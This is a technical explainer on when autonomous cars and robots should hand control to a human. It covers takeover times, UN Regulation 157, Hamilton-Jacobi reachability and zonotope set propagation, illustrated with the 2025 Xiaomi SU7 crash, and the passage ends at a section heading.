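# Formal reachability analysis and learned uncertainty as triggers for human takeover

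## What must a takeover trigger decide?

Many autonomous systems rely on a person as backup. A car that drives itself along a motorway needs its driver to take over at roadworks, and a software agent built on a language model needs its user to step in before it permanently deletes anything. Such systems need a takeover trigger, a rule that determines at each moment whether the system keeps control or hands it to a human. There are two main families of trigger. One uses formal reachability analysis to compute, from a mathematical model of the system, the situations in which failure can still be avoided. The other uses a model learned from data to predict what will happen next, and hands over control when the prediction is too uncertain.

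A crash in China involved most of the problems that either family of triggers has to deal with. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its assisted-driving function switched on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi's timeline, reproduced by Carscoops, the car issued an obstacle warning and began to brake. One second later the driver took control, steered left by 22 degrees and applied 31% brake pressure, then 38% a second later. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over. The car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h, and all three people in it died. These figures come from the manufacturer. The function was a driver aid, so the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout. Fortune (2025) reported that the car had already issued alerts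 because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel.

Control theory has a standard vocabulary for a scene like this. The *state* is the list of numbers that sums up the situation at one moment. For a car heading straight at a barrier two numbers will do, the remaining distance *s* and the speed *v*. The *control input*, *u*, is whatever the driver or the automation can choose, here how hard to brake. The *disturbance*, *d*, is whatever changes the state without anyone in the car choosing it, such as a wet patch that weakens the brakes. The *dynamics* are the equations for how the state changes under both:

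ds/dt = −v  and  dv/dt = −u + d

The distance *s* shrinks at the car's speed, and the speed falls at the rate set by the braking, minus any braking lost to the wet patch. The *failure set* contains every state that counts as failure, here those where *s* is zero and the car is still moving.

Even this toy model says something about the crash. Without disturbances a car needs a distance of v²/(2u) to stop. At 116 km/h, which is 32.2 metres per second, firm braking at 5 m/s² takes 104 metres. If the logged seconds are right, the warning came about four seconds and roughly 120 metres before the barrier, so a controller that braked firmly at once could just about have stopped. One more second at full speed leaves 88 metres, and the same braking is no longer enough. An emergency stop might still have worked, but it would have taken a driver who understood the situation immediately. For a trigger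 that hands over to a person, then, the distance to the barrier has to satisfy

s > v·T + v²/(2u)

where *T* is the time the person needs before acting. Most of the difficulty sits in *T*.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A trigger can raise a false alarm, handing over control when the system would have coped, or miss a danger, handing over too late or not at all. The SU7 crash looks like a missed danger because the car handed over with very little room left, even though the driver reacted within a second.

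A trigger that fires farther from the barrier catches more dangers but also produces more false alarms. A designer can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms only with better information about the state or the dynamics. When the backup is a human, the two errors also interact. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on drivers resuming control, cites an experiment by Huang and Pitts for the point that drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then decide not to respond. A trigger that fires too readily can therefore lead to a crash even when its request is correct.

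Crash evidence makes it hard to rely on a supervising driver to notice what a trigger misses or catches late. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, another driver aid. In 59 of the 109 crashes it analysed for hazard visibility, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's actions in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver either did not brake or braked less than one second before impact. Because the sample includes only crashes, it does not show how often drivers stepped in successfully.

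### Automatic fallback and human takeover

When a monitor detects trouble, it can either switch to an automatic fallback, such as a simple controller that brakes to a stop in the lane, or hand over to a person. A monitor that switches to a fallback is usually called a safety filter. It lets an action through if the action is safe and otherwise replaces it with a fallback action.

In most published experiments on takeover triggers, a robot or simulated car runs until the monitor fires, an automatic controller steps in, and the researchers count collisions and needless interventions. Applying those results to human takeover is an inference. The results on detection probably carry over, since a state is dangerous or not before anyone responds to it. The results on recovery don't, because an automatic controller acts within a fraction of a second and its designer knows what it will do next, whereas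 a person may take one second or twenty, do the wrong thing, or be asleep. False alarms also have different effects. A needless fallback wastes a little time, but a needless handover uses up attention and trust that later handovers will need.

Engineers can try to close the gap by including the person in the model, for example by assuming that the car carries on for *T* seconds after the request, but they then need a value for *T*.

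### How long people need

Researchers call this quantity the takeover time, but they have not always measured it the same way. The international standard defines it as the time from the takeover request to "the start of manual driving", which some researchers take to mean hands back on the wheel and others the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues use the second definition, typically a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel, because the time drivers need to get their hands and feet into position hardly differs between situations and so reveals little about whether they have understood the situation.

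On that definition, the most often quoted figure is a mean of 2.72 seconds, which Liang and colleagues take from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and others of 520 cases from the literature. The means of the individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because circumstances differed. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Takeover times also vary with the setting. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers that averaged only 1.14 seconds, well below the times in the wider literature, and Liang and colleagues warn that results from driving simulators may not hold on the road.

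The mean takeover time is the wrong number for a trigger because takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers at the fast end and a long tail of drivers who take far longer. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes an earlier simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in which 26 participants drove at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions, with and without a distracting task, and got takeover requests at random intervals. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. The upper figure isn't an emergency reaction time, since nothing urgent was happening and it partly reflects people who saw no reason to hurry. But a trigger that works well fires before the situation is critical, so these unhurried times are the relevant ones. Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range rather than the mean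 or median.

To meet the stopping condition at 116 km/h with firm braking after the takeover, the trigger must fire 191 metres before the barrier if the takeover takes 2.72 seconds, and about 740 metres before it if the takeover takes 19.79 seconds. The longer distance is beyond the sensor range of most cars.

The designer sets the time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the moment the human must be in control. Many studies use seven seconds for distracted drivers, although two of the experiments that Liang and colleagues review found this too short for a good grasp of the situation or for most drivers in real conditions. Across the studies they compare, the recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the drivers' takeover times leaves an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65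 seconds in the same studies. The SU7's driver made the first input within a second and had about three seconds left.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. In one experiment, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 to 2.98 to 3.47 seconds as the budget rose from 3 to 7 to 11 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the budget grows past the takeover time and getting worse once it is needlessly long. The evidence for the improvement is solid, but the evidence for the decline is weaker. In the studies they cite, longer budgets reduce comfort and efficiency, while safety mostly levels off, apart from the risk that drivers dismiss an early request. They present the curve as a hypothesis and call for simulator experiments to measure it. They would also replace fixed budgets with the car's prediction of the driver's takeover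 time plus a buffer, so that the trigger depends on the driver's state as well as the car's.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

Regulators have had to choose numbers without the curve. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h without further driver input. They operate on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. Unlike the SU7's driver aid, such a system is in primary control. The regulation calls the system's takeover request a transition demand.

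The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to give control back, and the manufacturer must declare the types of situation in advance. The demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, a phrase to which the regulation attaches no figure. What it does specify depends on the cause:

- For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop by itself before the event if the driver never responds.
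- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the demand must come upon detection.
- For a failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation, it must come immediately.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond to a takeover demand. The demand consists of a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and it must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is an automatic stop with hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before doing so, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The stop should normally be no harder than 4 m/s². At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers about 520 metres during a ten-second wait and a stop at 4 m/s², so the demand for a planned event has to come at least that far ahead.

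The regulation also requires the system to monitor the driver. The system must warn the driver unless it has detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand. If braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent an imminent collision, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

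The rules therefore require the system to ask the human to take over first and to use a fallback if the human does not respond. Ten seconds is ample for the average driver in the literature but too short for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's participants, so the automatic stop covers drivers who do not take over in time. This arrangement is weakest in unplanned events, when the driver has only the time left after the system detects the problem.

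This text has been in force since January 2023. A tracker of vehicle rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), lists four later supplements, and none of its summaries mentions a change to the transition demand. In June 2026, a UN forum approved a broader set of global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

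### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Regulation No. 157 does not specify how a system should recognise that it has reached its limits. A manufacturer can list conditions such as roadworks and heavy rain, but a trigger must also handle situations it cannot predict. A prediction may be uncertain for two reasons.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, so more data would not reduce it. A commuter who has taken the same bus for ten years knows that it comes anywhere from two minutes early to six minutes late, but still cannot predict when it will come this morning. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. A visitor who does not know whether the bus runs on a public holiday can check the timetable. For a car, the exact grip of the tyres on a wet road is largely aleatoric, while a barrier layout absent from its training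 data is a source of epistemic uncertainty. The boundary between the two is not fixed, because a grip sensor would let the car measure some of what had appeared random.

The distinction between uncertainty from unfamiliarity and uncertainty from noise matters for a takeover trigger because a handover helps mainly when the person has knowledge that the system lacks. A driver can often make sense of an odd set of barriers, but can't predict how the next wet patch will behave any better than the car can. Slowing down is usually a better response to the wet patch than a handover. A trigger that reacts to all uncertainty alike will tend to raise false alarms in situations that are noisy but familiar.

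Standard reachability analysis does not separate epistemic uncertainty from inherent variability. It assumes the worst disturbance within a chosen bound and computes a safety value function, which gives, for each state, the closest the system will come to failure under the best control. That function is only as trustworthy as the bound. Learned triggers are designed to measure epistemic uncertainty directly, for instance with an ensemble of models trained separately on the same task. If the method works, the models' predictions agree on how variable the wet road is but differ on the strange barriers.

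## How does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability set the trigger?

A car can be certain to crash well before it hits anything. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can bring the car to a state from which braking can no longer prevent one. A trigger therefore has to be based on which states make failure unavoidable. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds these states by working backwards from failure, which gives an answer for every state at once. Simulation is poorly suited to this because it checks one possible future at a time, as *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) points out.

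### From a distance to a game

The calculation starts from a signed distance, *l*(*x*), which is positive when the state *x* is outside the failure set and negative when it is inside. For a car heading straight at a stationary obstacle, *l* is the remaining distance *s*, which becomes negative past the front of the obstacle. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the signed distance turns the yes-or-no question of whether a system fails into a question about a number, which is much easier to compute with.

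The present distance says little about danger, since 30 metres is plenty at walking pace and very little on a motorway. What matters is the smallest distance over the whole future, assuming that the controller does its best. If *a* is the hardest braking the car can manage, it needs v²/(2a) to stop, so its closest approach to the obstacle is

V = s − v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres. At 30 metres from the obstacle its value is 5, meaning it can stop with five metres to spare. At 20 metres the value is −5, and the car will hit the obstacle whatever it does.

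If a wet patch can reduce braking by up to *D*, the calculation has to assume the full loss, and the value becomes s − v²/(2(a − D)). With *D* at 2 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop instead of 25.

Here the worst disturbance is obvious. In general it depends on what the controller does, so reachability analysis sets up a game. The controller picks its input *u* to make the closest approach as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance *d* to make it as small as possible. The outcome under best play on both sides is the safety value function:

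V(x) = min_δ max_u min_t l(x(t))

In this formula, x(t) is the state *t* seconds from now, and δ is the opponent's rule for responding to the controller's inputs. The opponent knows the controller's current input but not its future ones. Mitchell and colleagues gave the opponent this small advantage because they would rather overestimate the set of dangerous states than underestimate it. But the opponent can also change *d* abruptly. This assumption is reasonable for gusts of wind but can be far too pessimistic for an unknown constant, such as the weight of the luggage.

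The opponent can also represent another person. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2019) treated the driver of a neighbouring car as the disturbance, so their value function covered even a driver who was trying to cause a collision.

### The equation for the value function

Nobody can try out every control signal against every disturbance. Dynamic programming avoids this by relating the value at each state to the values an instant later. For a horizon that ends at time *T*, the result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, given here in the form used by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*:

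min{ l(x) − V(x,t),  ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x,u,d) } = 0,  with V(x,T) = l(x)

The function *f* is the dynamics, and the gradient ∇V shows how the value changes with each state variable. Their product is the rate at which the system's motion changes the value. In the equation, the smaller of the two terms in the braces is always zero. If the first term is zero, the system is at its closest approach now. If it is positive, the closest approach lies ahead and the second term must be zero, so the value stays constant under best play.

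The braking car makes it possible to check this by hand. Leaving out the wet patch, the gradient of s − v²/(2a) is 1 in the direction of distance and −v/a in the direction of speed. Distance changes at the rate −v and speed at the rate −u, so the value changes at the rate

−v + (v/a)·u = −v·(1 − u/a)

Under full braking, the margin stays constant, as the equation requires. At 20 m/s, the car loses 10 metres of margin every second with half braking and 20 metres with no braking.

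The time *t* has dropped out of this check because a car that can stop in 2.5 seconds gains nothing from a longer horizon. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that for many systems the value function stops changing as the horizon grows. It may still have kinks, where the gradient does not exist, so mathematicians use a generalised solution called a viscosity solution. Mitchell and colleagues proved, for a closely related equation, that the viscosity solution marks exactly the states from which the opponent can force failure within the horizon. They allowed the opponent to freeze the car once it was inside a barrier, because a calculation based only on the final instant would count the car as safe if it had driven through the barrier and out the other side before time ran out.

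Engineers usually solve the equation in advance on a grid of states, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables. While driving, the car only has to look up the stored value.

### The Bellman form

In discrete time the same idea takes one line. If x′ is the state one step later, then

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x′) }

The value is the smaller of the current distance and the smallest future distance. This definition gives a Bellman equation. Reinforcement learning solves such equations by trial and error, so it can be used to learn the value function when a grid would be too large.

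Unfortunately it has too many solutions. A value of −1,000 in every state satisfies it, provided that *l* is never lower than that, and a learning algorithm could settle there. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which uses the opposite sign convention, describes the remedy that Fisac and others introduced in 2019, a discount factor γ slightly below 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the disturbance as well. In the notation used here, the discounted equation is

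V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x′) }

Each update now multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This makes the update a contraction, so there is only one solution. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this property guarantees convergence for temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves the estimate for one state towards the estimate for the next.

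The discount also makes the value too optimistic, because it mixes in the present distance at every step. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 24 metres from the obstacle, one metre too close to stop. With steps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the discounted value is about +1.1 metres, so a trigger based on it would treat the state as safe even though the car can't stop in time. With a factor of 0.999, the value is about −0.8 metres, which has the right sign. The discounted value approaches the true value as γ approaches 1, so designers who use this form have to check how close to 1 γ needs to be.

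### Switching at the boundary

The states with a negative value make up the backward reachable tube. From any of them, the worst disturbance leads to failure within the time horizon whatever the controller does. Bansal and colleagues distinguish the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the horizon. A trigger needs the tube because it has to account for failures at any time within the horizon.

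For the braking car, the edge of the tube is the curve s = v²/(2a), which gives 6.25 metres at 10 m/s, 25 metres at 20 m/s and 56.25 metres at 30 m/s. The tube can be much less regular in shape. Mitchell and colleagues considered two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The tube around one of them stretches many miles ahead but hardly at all behind, because aircraft always move forward.

Fisac and colleagues use the value function as a switching rule. While V(x) is above zero, the system may apply any control input. When V(x) reaches zero, the safety controller applies the input that raises the value fastest against the worst disturbance. They call the rule least restrictive because intervening earlier would forbid actions from which the system could still recover. Intervening at the edge of the safe region is enough, since a system that moves continuously can leave the region only by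 crossing that edge. If the controller waited any longer, the system could enter states where the worst disturbance guarantees failure.

However, the rule is least restrictive only relative to the worst case. A car that allows for the wet patch brakes at 33.3 metres even on a dry road, where 25 metres would be enough, and a passenger would reasonably call that a false alarm.

Automatic emergency braking is a natural application. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a review, cites prototypes that decide when to brake by checking whether a collision has become inevitable. Some researchers consider this check more robust than the usual measure, time to collision.

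Wang and colleagues warn that hard switching can make the controls chatter, or flip rapidly back and forth, if the main controller keeps steering towards the boundary. Leung and colleagues object that the safety controller ignores what the planner was trying to do. Their alternative leaves the planner in charge and, once the value falls below a small buffer, rules out only the inputs that would let the value fall further. They tested this on a full-scale car that had to swap lanes with another car, starting side by side with little time and distance. The test car avoided collisions even when the other driver behaved dangerously, and it drove more smoothly than with hard switching at a similar level of safety. Handing over to a person leaves less room for such compromises. A trigger that chattered would pass the car back and forth between driver and automation, so there needs to be some margin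 between the point where the automation asks for help and the point where it takes control back.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds for the real car only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the trigger assumes braking of 8 m/s² but worn tyres deliver only 6. A car that starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle then hits it at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. The designer could have covered this with a disturbance bound of 2 m/s², but only by anticipating the problem. A larger bound covers more unexpected conditions, but it also enlarges the tube, so the trigger fires earlier even in ordinary driving.

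The method also assumes that the system knows its own state exactly. If the sensors overestimate the distance by two metres, the car brakes two metres late and hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. Designers can add a margin for sensor error, which the value function does not include by default. The calculation also leaves out any obstacle that the sensors miss.

Fisac and colleagues worked on the problem of wrong bounds. They flew a small quadrotor that was learning to move up and down near the ground, then switched on a fan it had never encountered. The airflow could drive the aircraft into the ground even when the safety controller was working as designed. They added a check that uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the disturbance at each state along with an error band. With this check, the system detected that its measurements no longer fitted the model and stayed away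 from the disturbed region.

They also proved that the bound does not have to hold everywhere. If it holds at every state where the value equals some α ≥ 0, the safety controller can keep the system's value from dropping below α. The controller can therefore intervene early, at a higher value, when confidence in the model drops near the edge of the safe set. This makes the safety filter more robust, but the method still relies on finding some level at which the bound holds.

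### Why a person needs an earlier boundary

This method assumes that the best control follows as soon as the trigger fires, which is nearly true of an automatic brake but not of a person. Fisac and colleagues mention the poor accident record of handoffs to pilots as a reason to build safety into the automation.

At the ordinary boundary, the braking car can avoid a crash only by braking fully and immediately. If it instead asks its driver to take over 25 metres before the obstacle and continues at 20 m/s, it reaches the obstacle in 1.25 seconds. Drivers in the literature take an average of 2.72 seconds to make a first deliberate input. Even a driver who reacted instantly but braked at 5 m/s² would hit the obstacle at 12 m/s.

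Suppose now that the driver needs 2.72 seconds to take over and then brakes at 5 m/s². The car covers 54.4 metres before the driver responds and 40 metres while braking, so it must request takeover with at least 94.4 metres left. It can make the request later if it slows down while waiting for the driver, as many systems do. Liang and colleagues include such fallback actions in their description of the takeover process. If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², it travels 47.0 metres during the wait and its speed falls to 14.56 m/s. The driver then needs 21.2 metres to stop, for a total of 68.2 metres.

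| Who brakes | Before that | Latest distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, at 8 m/s² | No delay | 25 m |
| Driver, at 5 m/s² | No delay | 40 m |
| Driver, at 5 m/s² | 2.72 s, slowing at 2 m/s² | 68.2 m |
| Driver, at 5 m/s² | 2.72 s at constant speed | 94.4 m |
| Driver, at 5 m/s² | 10 s at constant speed | 240 m |
| Nobody needs to | 10 s, slowing at 2 m/s² | 100 m |

In the last row, the car stops by itself just as the ten seconds end. When a driver is slow to take over, the automation's actions during the wait therefore matter more than how hard the driver eventually brakes.

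### The two-stage handover rule

The same reasoning works for systems more complicated than a car on a straight road, and it has two stages.

1. Compute the states from which the human can recover. This is the ordinary reachability calculation with the human's abilities in place of the machine's, for example braking of 5 m/s² instead of 8. Call the resulting value function V_H.
2. Step back from those states through the takeover time, using whatever the automation will actually do while it waits.

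The second stage is a variation on the Bellman equation. Start with W₀ = V_H, and for each time step of the wait compute

W_{k+1}(x) = min{ V_H(x), min_d W_k(x′) }

where x′ is now the next state under the automation's own behaviour. The maximum over *u* has disappeared because nobody is choosing the best input during the wait. The disturbance is still at its worst. After enough steps to cover the takeover time, W is the smallest margin that the human could inherit at any moment of the wait, and the trigger must fire before it falls below zero. The rule checks every moment because the person may take control sooner than expected, perhaps halfway through a lane change.

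For a car that holds constant speed until the driver takes over and brakes, this gives W = s − v·T − v²/(2a_H), where a_H is the driver's braking deceleration and T is the takeover time. The trigger fires when W reaches zero, at the 94.4 metres calculated above. A real trigger would need a longer T than the mean used in that calculation.

The two boundaries divide the road into three zones. Beyond 94.4 metres, there is still time to ask the driver to take over. Between 94.4 and 25 metres, it is too late to ask but not too late to brake, so calling the driver is not enough. The automation has to do the braking and can hand over afterwards. Within 25 metres, it is too late even to brake. The Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui appears to have been in the middle zone when it gave its warning, with just enough room for immediate firm braking but far too little for a driver with an average takeover time.

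The closest published precedent is *Safe Transitions From Automated to Manual Driving Using Driver Controllability Estimation* by Nilsson, Falcone and Vinter (2015). They describe each driver's abilities as a set of vehicle states, called the driver controllability set, and estimate its limits from how that person normally drives. The method classifies a handover as safe only if reachability analysis shows that the car will start and stay within this set throughout the transition. They estimated the sets of four drivers from highway and city driving and tested transitions in real vehicles. This shows that the method can run on a real system, but four drivers are too few to show how well it predicts who will cope. Basing the set on normal driving is cautious, since most people can brake harder in an emergency than they usually do. If a driver's everyday braking never exceeds 3 m/s², the request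 in the example has to come at 121 metres instead of 94.4.

In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) use a simpler rule to call a remote supervisor when a self-driving car merges onto a highway. The supervisor takes control if the merging car and a car already on the highway could both reach the merge point within a chosen horizon by accelerating as hard as possible. They set the horizon to between five and eight seconds, the time that people needed to take control safely in at least one earlier setting. This accounts for the delay but skips the first stage, because the rule doesn't check whether the supervisor can still resolve the situation. Hickert and colleagues aim for the safety of an attentive human driver, and acknowledge that the system remains subject to human error.

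### When supervisors draw their own boundary

People do not always wait for a request to take over. A supervisor who sees a robot heading for an obstacle may step in because the robot looks about to crash, even if it would have turned away in time. The same problem would arise with the braking car: a driver who thinks of 5 m/s² as hard braking will expect the car to brake by 40 metres and may well hit the pedal when it has not, although the automation could have waited until 25 metres.

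McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) modelled this behaviour in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. They assume that a supervisor judges danger using a possibly wrong internal model of the robot's dynamics. This internal model determines a value function and a safe set, just as the true dynamics would. The supervisor intervenes when the value under the internal model falls to a personal threshold, with some random noise. A needless intervention, or false positive, occurs when the state looks unsafe to the supervisor but the robot has detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

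McPherson and colleagues fitted the model to each person by computing a library of value functions for robots with different turning abilities and picking the one that best explained where that person stepped in. The robots then used that person's safe set instead of the true one, so they turned away from obstacles earlier. If the model is right, a robot that still crosses the supervisor's boundary must have failed to see the obstacle, so the supervisor does need to step in.

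To test this, they recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 to supervise simulated robots that moved at constant speed and had a limited turning rate. Participants first drove a robot themselves for a minute. They then watched robots approach obstacles and indicated when they would intervene, which supplied the data for the fit. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. The robots had an 80% chance of detecting each obstacle, and participants had to remove the ones the robots missed. Participants lost half as many points for removing an obstacle as for a crash, and a new obstacle appeared elsewhere each time, so clearing the screen was not a good strategy.

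Each participant worked with three kinds of team. The standard team turned away at the boundary computed from the true dynamics, the learned team used the participant's own fitted boundary, and the conservative team treated every obstacle as twice its real size. The analysis covers 11 participants.

| Team | Needless interventions per trial | Compared with standard | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
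| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58.3% | 55.4% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37.3% | 29% |

The learned and conservative boundaries both reduced needless interventions significantly compared with the standard one (p = 0.0328 and p < 0.01, respectively). The data used for the fit help explain why. Participants intervened 440 times in the second phase, 397 of them while the robot could still have avoided the obstacle by itself. A robot that turns at the last safe moment will therefore alarm most of the people watching it.

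The case for learning each person's boundary is weaker. The conservative team had even fewer needless interventions than the learned team, though the difference was not significant, and the conservative method required no data about the supervisor. The learned boundary allowed shorter detours for 9 of the 11 participants, but participants showed no clear preference for it over the conservative one. Trust did not improve significantly over the standard team either. With 11 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also did not test a takeover like the one in the braking example, since participants removed obstacles and never had to regain control of a moving vehicle.

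## How does set propagation set the trigger?

Set propagation starts from the car's current state and computes every state the car could be in over the next few seconds. If none of those states is in the failure set, the car cannot crash within that time. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead works backwards from failure and gives an answer for every state in advance.

Working forwards suits traffic because nobody can prepare for every scene in advance. Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that a car with five lanes and ten other road users around it could face 10⁸² distinct situations, even if each variable takes only 20 values. A car that computes forwards has to deal only with the situation it is in. It needs to compute a set of states because a single best guess would ignore uncertainty about what other drivers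 will decide and errors in the car's own observations, both of which *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) describes.

### Moving a zonotope forward

A computer needs a compact way to store a set that contains infinitely many states. One common choice is the zonotope, which consists of a centre *c* and a list of vectors, the generators g₁ to g_k. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define it as

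Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_k g_k, with every α between −1 and 1 }

Each generator points in a direction in which the state is uncertain, and its length shows by how much. With two state variables, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees.

Moving the set forward by one time step takes two operations. The linear map applies the equations of motion by multiplying the centre and every generator by the same matrix. The Minkowski sum then adds the effect of unknown inputs, producing a set that contains every sum of one point from the mapped set and one point from the set of input effects. For zonotopes, this sum takes very little computation because the computer only adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators. Althoff and colleagues note that the same operation takes a lot of computation for general polytopes, the wider family of flat-sided shapes.

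Take a car whose sensors place it at 0 ± 0.5 metres, moving at 10 ± 0.5 m/s. Its acceleration *a* is unknown, but it stays within ±2 m/s² and is constant over each half-second step. The position *p* and speed *v* at the end of a step are

p′ = p + 0.5v + 0.125a  and  v′ = v + 0.5a

The initial set is centred at (0, 10) and has two generators, (0.5, 0) for the error in position and (0, 0.5) for the error in speed. In the first step, the linear map moves the centre to (5, 10). It also tilts the speed generator to (0.25, 0.5), because a car that is half a metre per second faster travels a quarter of a metre further. The Minkowski sum adds a third generator, (0.25, 1), for the unknown acceleration. The second step repeats both operations on the new set.

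| Time | Centre | Generators | Position half-width | Speed half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | (0, 10) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | (5, 10) | (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.5), (0.25, 1) | 1.0 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 s | (10, 10) | (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 1), (0.25, 1) | 2.0 m | 2.5 m/s |

The position half-width is the sum of the generators' first entries, and the speed half-width is the sum of their second entries. After one second, the car is between 8 and 12 metres, travelling at 7.5 to 12.5 m/s. It cannot have reached a barrier 13 metres away. If the barrier is 11 metres away, some possible states lie beyond it, so a trigger based on this set has to fire.

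The set keeps growing, and the part due to the unknown acceleration grows with the square of time. The position half-width reaches 11 metres after three seconds and 18.5 metres after four.

### Over-approximation and its direction

An over-approximation is a computed set that is certain to contain the true set and is usually larger. If it does not touch the failure set, the true set doesn't either, which proves that the car is safe. If it does, the alarm may still be false, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the car can never reach. An under-approximation lies inside the true set, so it can prove that a dangerous state is reachable but can't prove that the car is safe.

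Engineers settle for approximations because, for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state, as Althoff and colleagues explain.

Simplifying a computed set can make it too large. In the car example, suppose a programmer replaces the final zonotope with the smallest upright box around it, which is simpler to store. The half-widths stay the same, but the area of the set grows from 9 to 20 (in metres times metres per second). The box now includes a car that is 12 metres along and travelling at only 7.5 m/s. No car can be in that state, because a car must accelerate throughout to get that far and would arrive at 12.5 m/s. If the failure set touches only that corner of the box, the trigger raises a false alarm.

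Steering causes a similar excess, because it makes the equations nonlinear. If a car travels 10 metres in a straight line on a heading that is uncertain by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) to either side, its possible end points form an arc. A zonotope is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so one that covers the arc must also cover the space between the arc and its chord. At the widest point, this adds 20 centimetres of positions where the car cannot end up. The next step starts from this enlarged set, so it carries the impossible positions forward and adds an error of its own.

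Designers can limit this growth by using shorter time steps or splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. Althoff and colleagues also describe curved, non-convex sets, such as polynomial zonotopes, that fit nonlinear motion more tightly. A collision check must also cover the time between steps, since two cars can collide then.

Over-approximation protects against errors in the calculation but, like the Hamilton-Jacobi guarantee, not against errors in the model. Althoff and colleagues describe a test for model errors, reachset conformance checking, which shows whether a model captures every recorded behaviour of the real system but can't test behaviour that nobody has recorded.

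### Verifying every plan on the road

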